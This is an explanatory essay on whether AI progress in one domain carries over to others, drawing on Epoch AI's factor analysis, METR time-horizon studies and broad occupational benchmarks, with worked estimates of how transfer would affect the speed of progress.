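Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

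The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which is only borderline significant, separates models that are good at using software and completing office tasks from models that are good at video and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a similar pattern in May 2026, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics. But this shows only that transfer from programming to mathematics is incomplete, since Claude could have been even worse at mathematics without the focus on programming.

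### Evidence that could separate them

Suppose the developer in the example also tests an eleventh domain that has no team. The score in that domain rises with the other ten if there is transfer and stays flat if there isn't. If the developer sets up a team for the eleventh domain in the fourth year, the improvement before then measures transfer, and any increase in the rate of improvement afterwards measures what direct training adds.

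If a test is written after several generations of models have been released, none of them can have trained on its questions. Rising scores from one generation to the next would then show real improvement at that kind of task, but they would show transfer only if the kind of task was also new.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch AI keeps secret, and that developers seem unlikely to have trained on it after pretraining. Models also do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones on MirrorCode, a test that asks them to rebuild existing programs. Both results count against the strictest version of the coverage view, but they are weaker evidence about distant domains, because the models may have trained on other games, and agents can sometimes handle a rare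 language by working through a common one.

When Epoch AI has models play a long strategic board game repeatedly, they do fairly well at first but have improved little, if at all, with practice. A high score on the common factor therefore doesn't guarantee every ability that people associate with general intelligence, such as learning from experience.

Better tests are hard to run, both because training data is secret and because of how benchmarks become known. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. Once a benchmark is famous, developers have a reason to train for it, so a later rise in scores no longer shows transfer.

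### Task horizons in different domains

Correlations show whether scores move together, but not how much performance differs between domains or how fast it is improving in each. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures both with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of tasks, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR fits a curve in which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor, about 1.8 on its own software tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

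METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to published benchmark results. Horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tests that require a model to operate a computer by sight or use websites, probably in part because models often clicked in the wrong place. These figures are for models from early 2025 and are now out of date.

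Growth rates differed much less. Horizons doubled every two to six months in the stronger domains and at a similar rate in computer use. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or almost two years at four months per doubling. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but Tesla's driving software doubled its horizon only about every 20 months. That software is a separate system trained to drive, so its slower progress is weak evidence about transfer within language models.

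Similar growth rates are consistent with general improvement, but the ten separate teams in the example would also produce them. METR also warns that benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning, and that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Its data included almost nothing on management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it has continued to update, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

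*Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons across a wider range of domains for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days in METR's results for agents with tools. The two trends were close until GPT-4 and then separated. One explanation is that much of the later progress came from written reasoning and tools, which are useful in many domains. But the two studies used different tasks, and *Think Fast*'s estimates of growth rates in individual domains were noisy and appeared to vary.

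### A broad test of professional work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on much more of the economy. They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's database of occupations and wrote realistic cases of each. People with experience of the work rated responses from 41 models. They found 60% of responses good enough to use without edits and 27% better than an average worker's. Among tasks that involve text, success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair.

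Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models improved from about 60% to 70% on tasks of about an hour and a half. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is the "rising tide" in the paper's title. Similar gains across task lengths don't establish that models improved equally in every occupation.

The study also shows why comparing domains by growth in horizons can mislead. The log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell by 0.27 when a task took ten times as long. On METR's software tasks, the same change lowers them by about 2. An increase in the success rate from 60% to 70% raises the log-odds by 0.44, so at the higher rate a model can handle tasks about 10^(0.44 / 0.27), or 43, times as long. That is more than five doublings in 15 months. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, which reflects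 this same modest rise in success.

No developer is likely to have built a separate training environment for each of 6,648 tasks, so success on so many of them suggests that models reuse at least some skills across tasks. But many of the tasks require ordinary professional writing, which is common in training data. Mertens and colleagues also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model seemed likely to save time, which removed much of the work where models might have failed.

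More recent models still fail most of the tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 longer assignments, such as laying out a circuit board or analysing genome data. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completed 45.9%. The test spans 55 sub-industries but has only two legal tasks and one in the social sciences, so it can't show whether progress is even across domains. On Snorkel AI's other tests, the leading model varies by field. Gemini 4 Argon is first in legal work with 46.0% but third in manufacturing with 19.5%, where Meta's Muse Wonder scores 27.8%. If a single ability determined performance in every field, the models would rank in the same order everywhere, but when the leading models are so close overall, small differences between domains or chance could also change the order.

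### What the views imply for the speed of progress

Even weak transfer between domains would speed up progress considerably. Suppose there are 100 domains, a developer can train ten of them a year, and direct training raises a domain's score by 10 points. Without transfer, the average score rises by 1 point a year. If each untrained domain also gains 2 points, a fifth of the gain from direct training, the average rises by 2.8 points. To match that without transfer, the developer would have to train 28 domains a year, each with its own data, environments and checks.

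*Why reasoning models will generalize*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that gains will spread because training on checkable problems teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, which helps with many kinds of task. Amodei reaches a similar conclusion from the variety of the training. The essay's argument assumes that poor use of reasoning limits models in other domains. But a model that doesn't know how a particular court handles a type of case may gain little by thinking for longer. Experiments on single domains give the essay's argument only partial support, since Hu and colleagues found that gains often failed to carry over.

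Patel's argument about the many small skills specific to one workplace counts against advances arriving in many domains at once. It holds only if training elsewhere does little for these skills and models can't learn them on the job. Karpathy's claim is more limited. According to The Decoder, he thinks fields where answers can be clearly checked, such as programming and mathematics, are gaining more than writing or consulting. This could be true even with considerable transfer, as long as direct training adds more.

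In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks where else computers can grade answers automatically, and how far gains in those areas spill over into others. Even with little spillover, progress could be broad if developers found ways to automate grading in enough domains. Epoch AI expects that in the contingent world, where transfer is weak, capabilities would keep improving quite generally as long as investment lasts, but every gain "must be paid for". A cut in spending would then slow progress most in the domains where training stopped, whereas with strong transfer those domains would still benefit from work elsewhere.

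AI could also make it less expensive to train models separately for each domain. Models that program well can build simulated workplaces, generate tasks and write software to check the answers. They are less likely to identify correctly what counts as a good answer in a field where they are weak, so experts would still have to supply or review the standards for judging answers. Cheaper training would probably speed up progress more in accounting, where many errors are easy to define, than in management, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

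### AI research as a special case

AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics, and AI developers have strong reasons to train models for it, as well as the experts, records and computers to do so. If models automate most of this research, that will show they can do work they were heavily trained for, but it won't show that the ability carries over to medicine or law. Epoch AI adds that the most important AI research happens inside the leading companies, where outsiders can see little of it, and that realistic tests need expensive computing.

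Automated AI research could still speed up progress in other domains. It might find training methods that need fewer examples, or produce training environments for hundreds of occupations at low cost. Models could then be trained better or more cheaply for legal work, even if skill at AI research had no direct effect on it. How soon they improved would depend on how quickly developers could obtain legal data and expert judgements, which faster programming does not provide.

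*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using benchmark data to detect a sudden acceleration in capabilities, which some researchers expect from automated AI research. But the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component mostly test science, programming and mathematics, so a faster rise in the index could come from those fields alone. To find out whether progress had also accelerated elsewhere, researchers would need separate measures for domains such as nursing and management, and a record of when developers began training for each.
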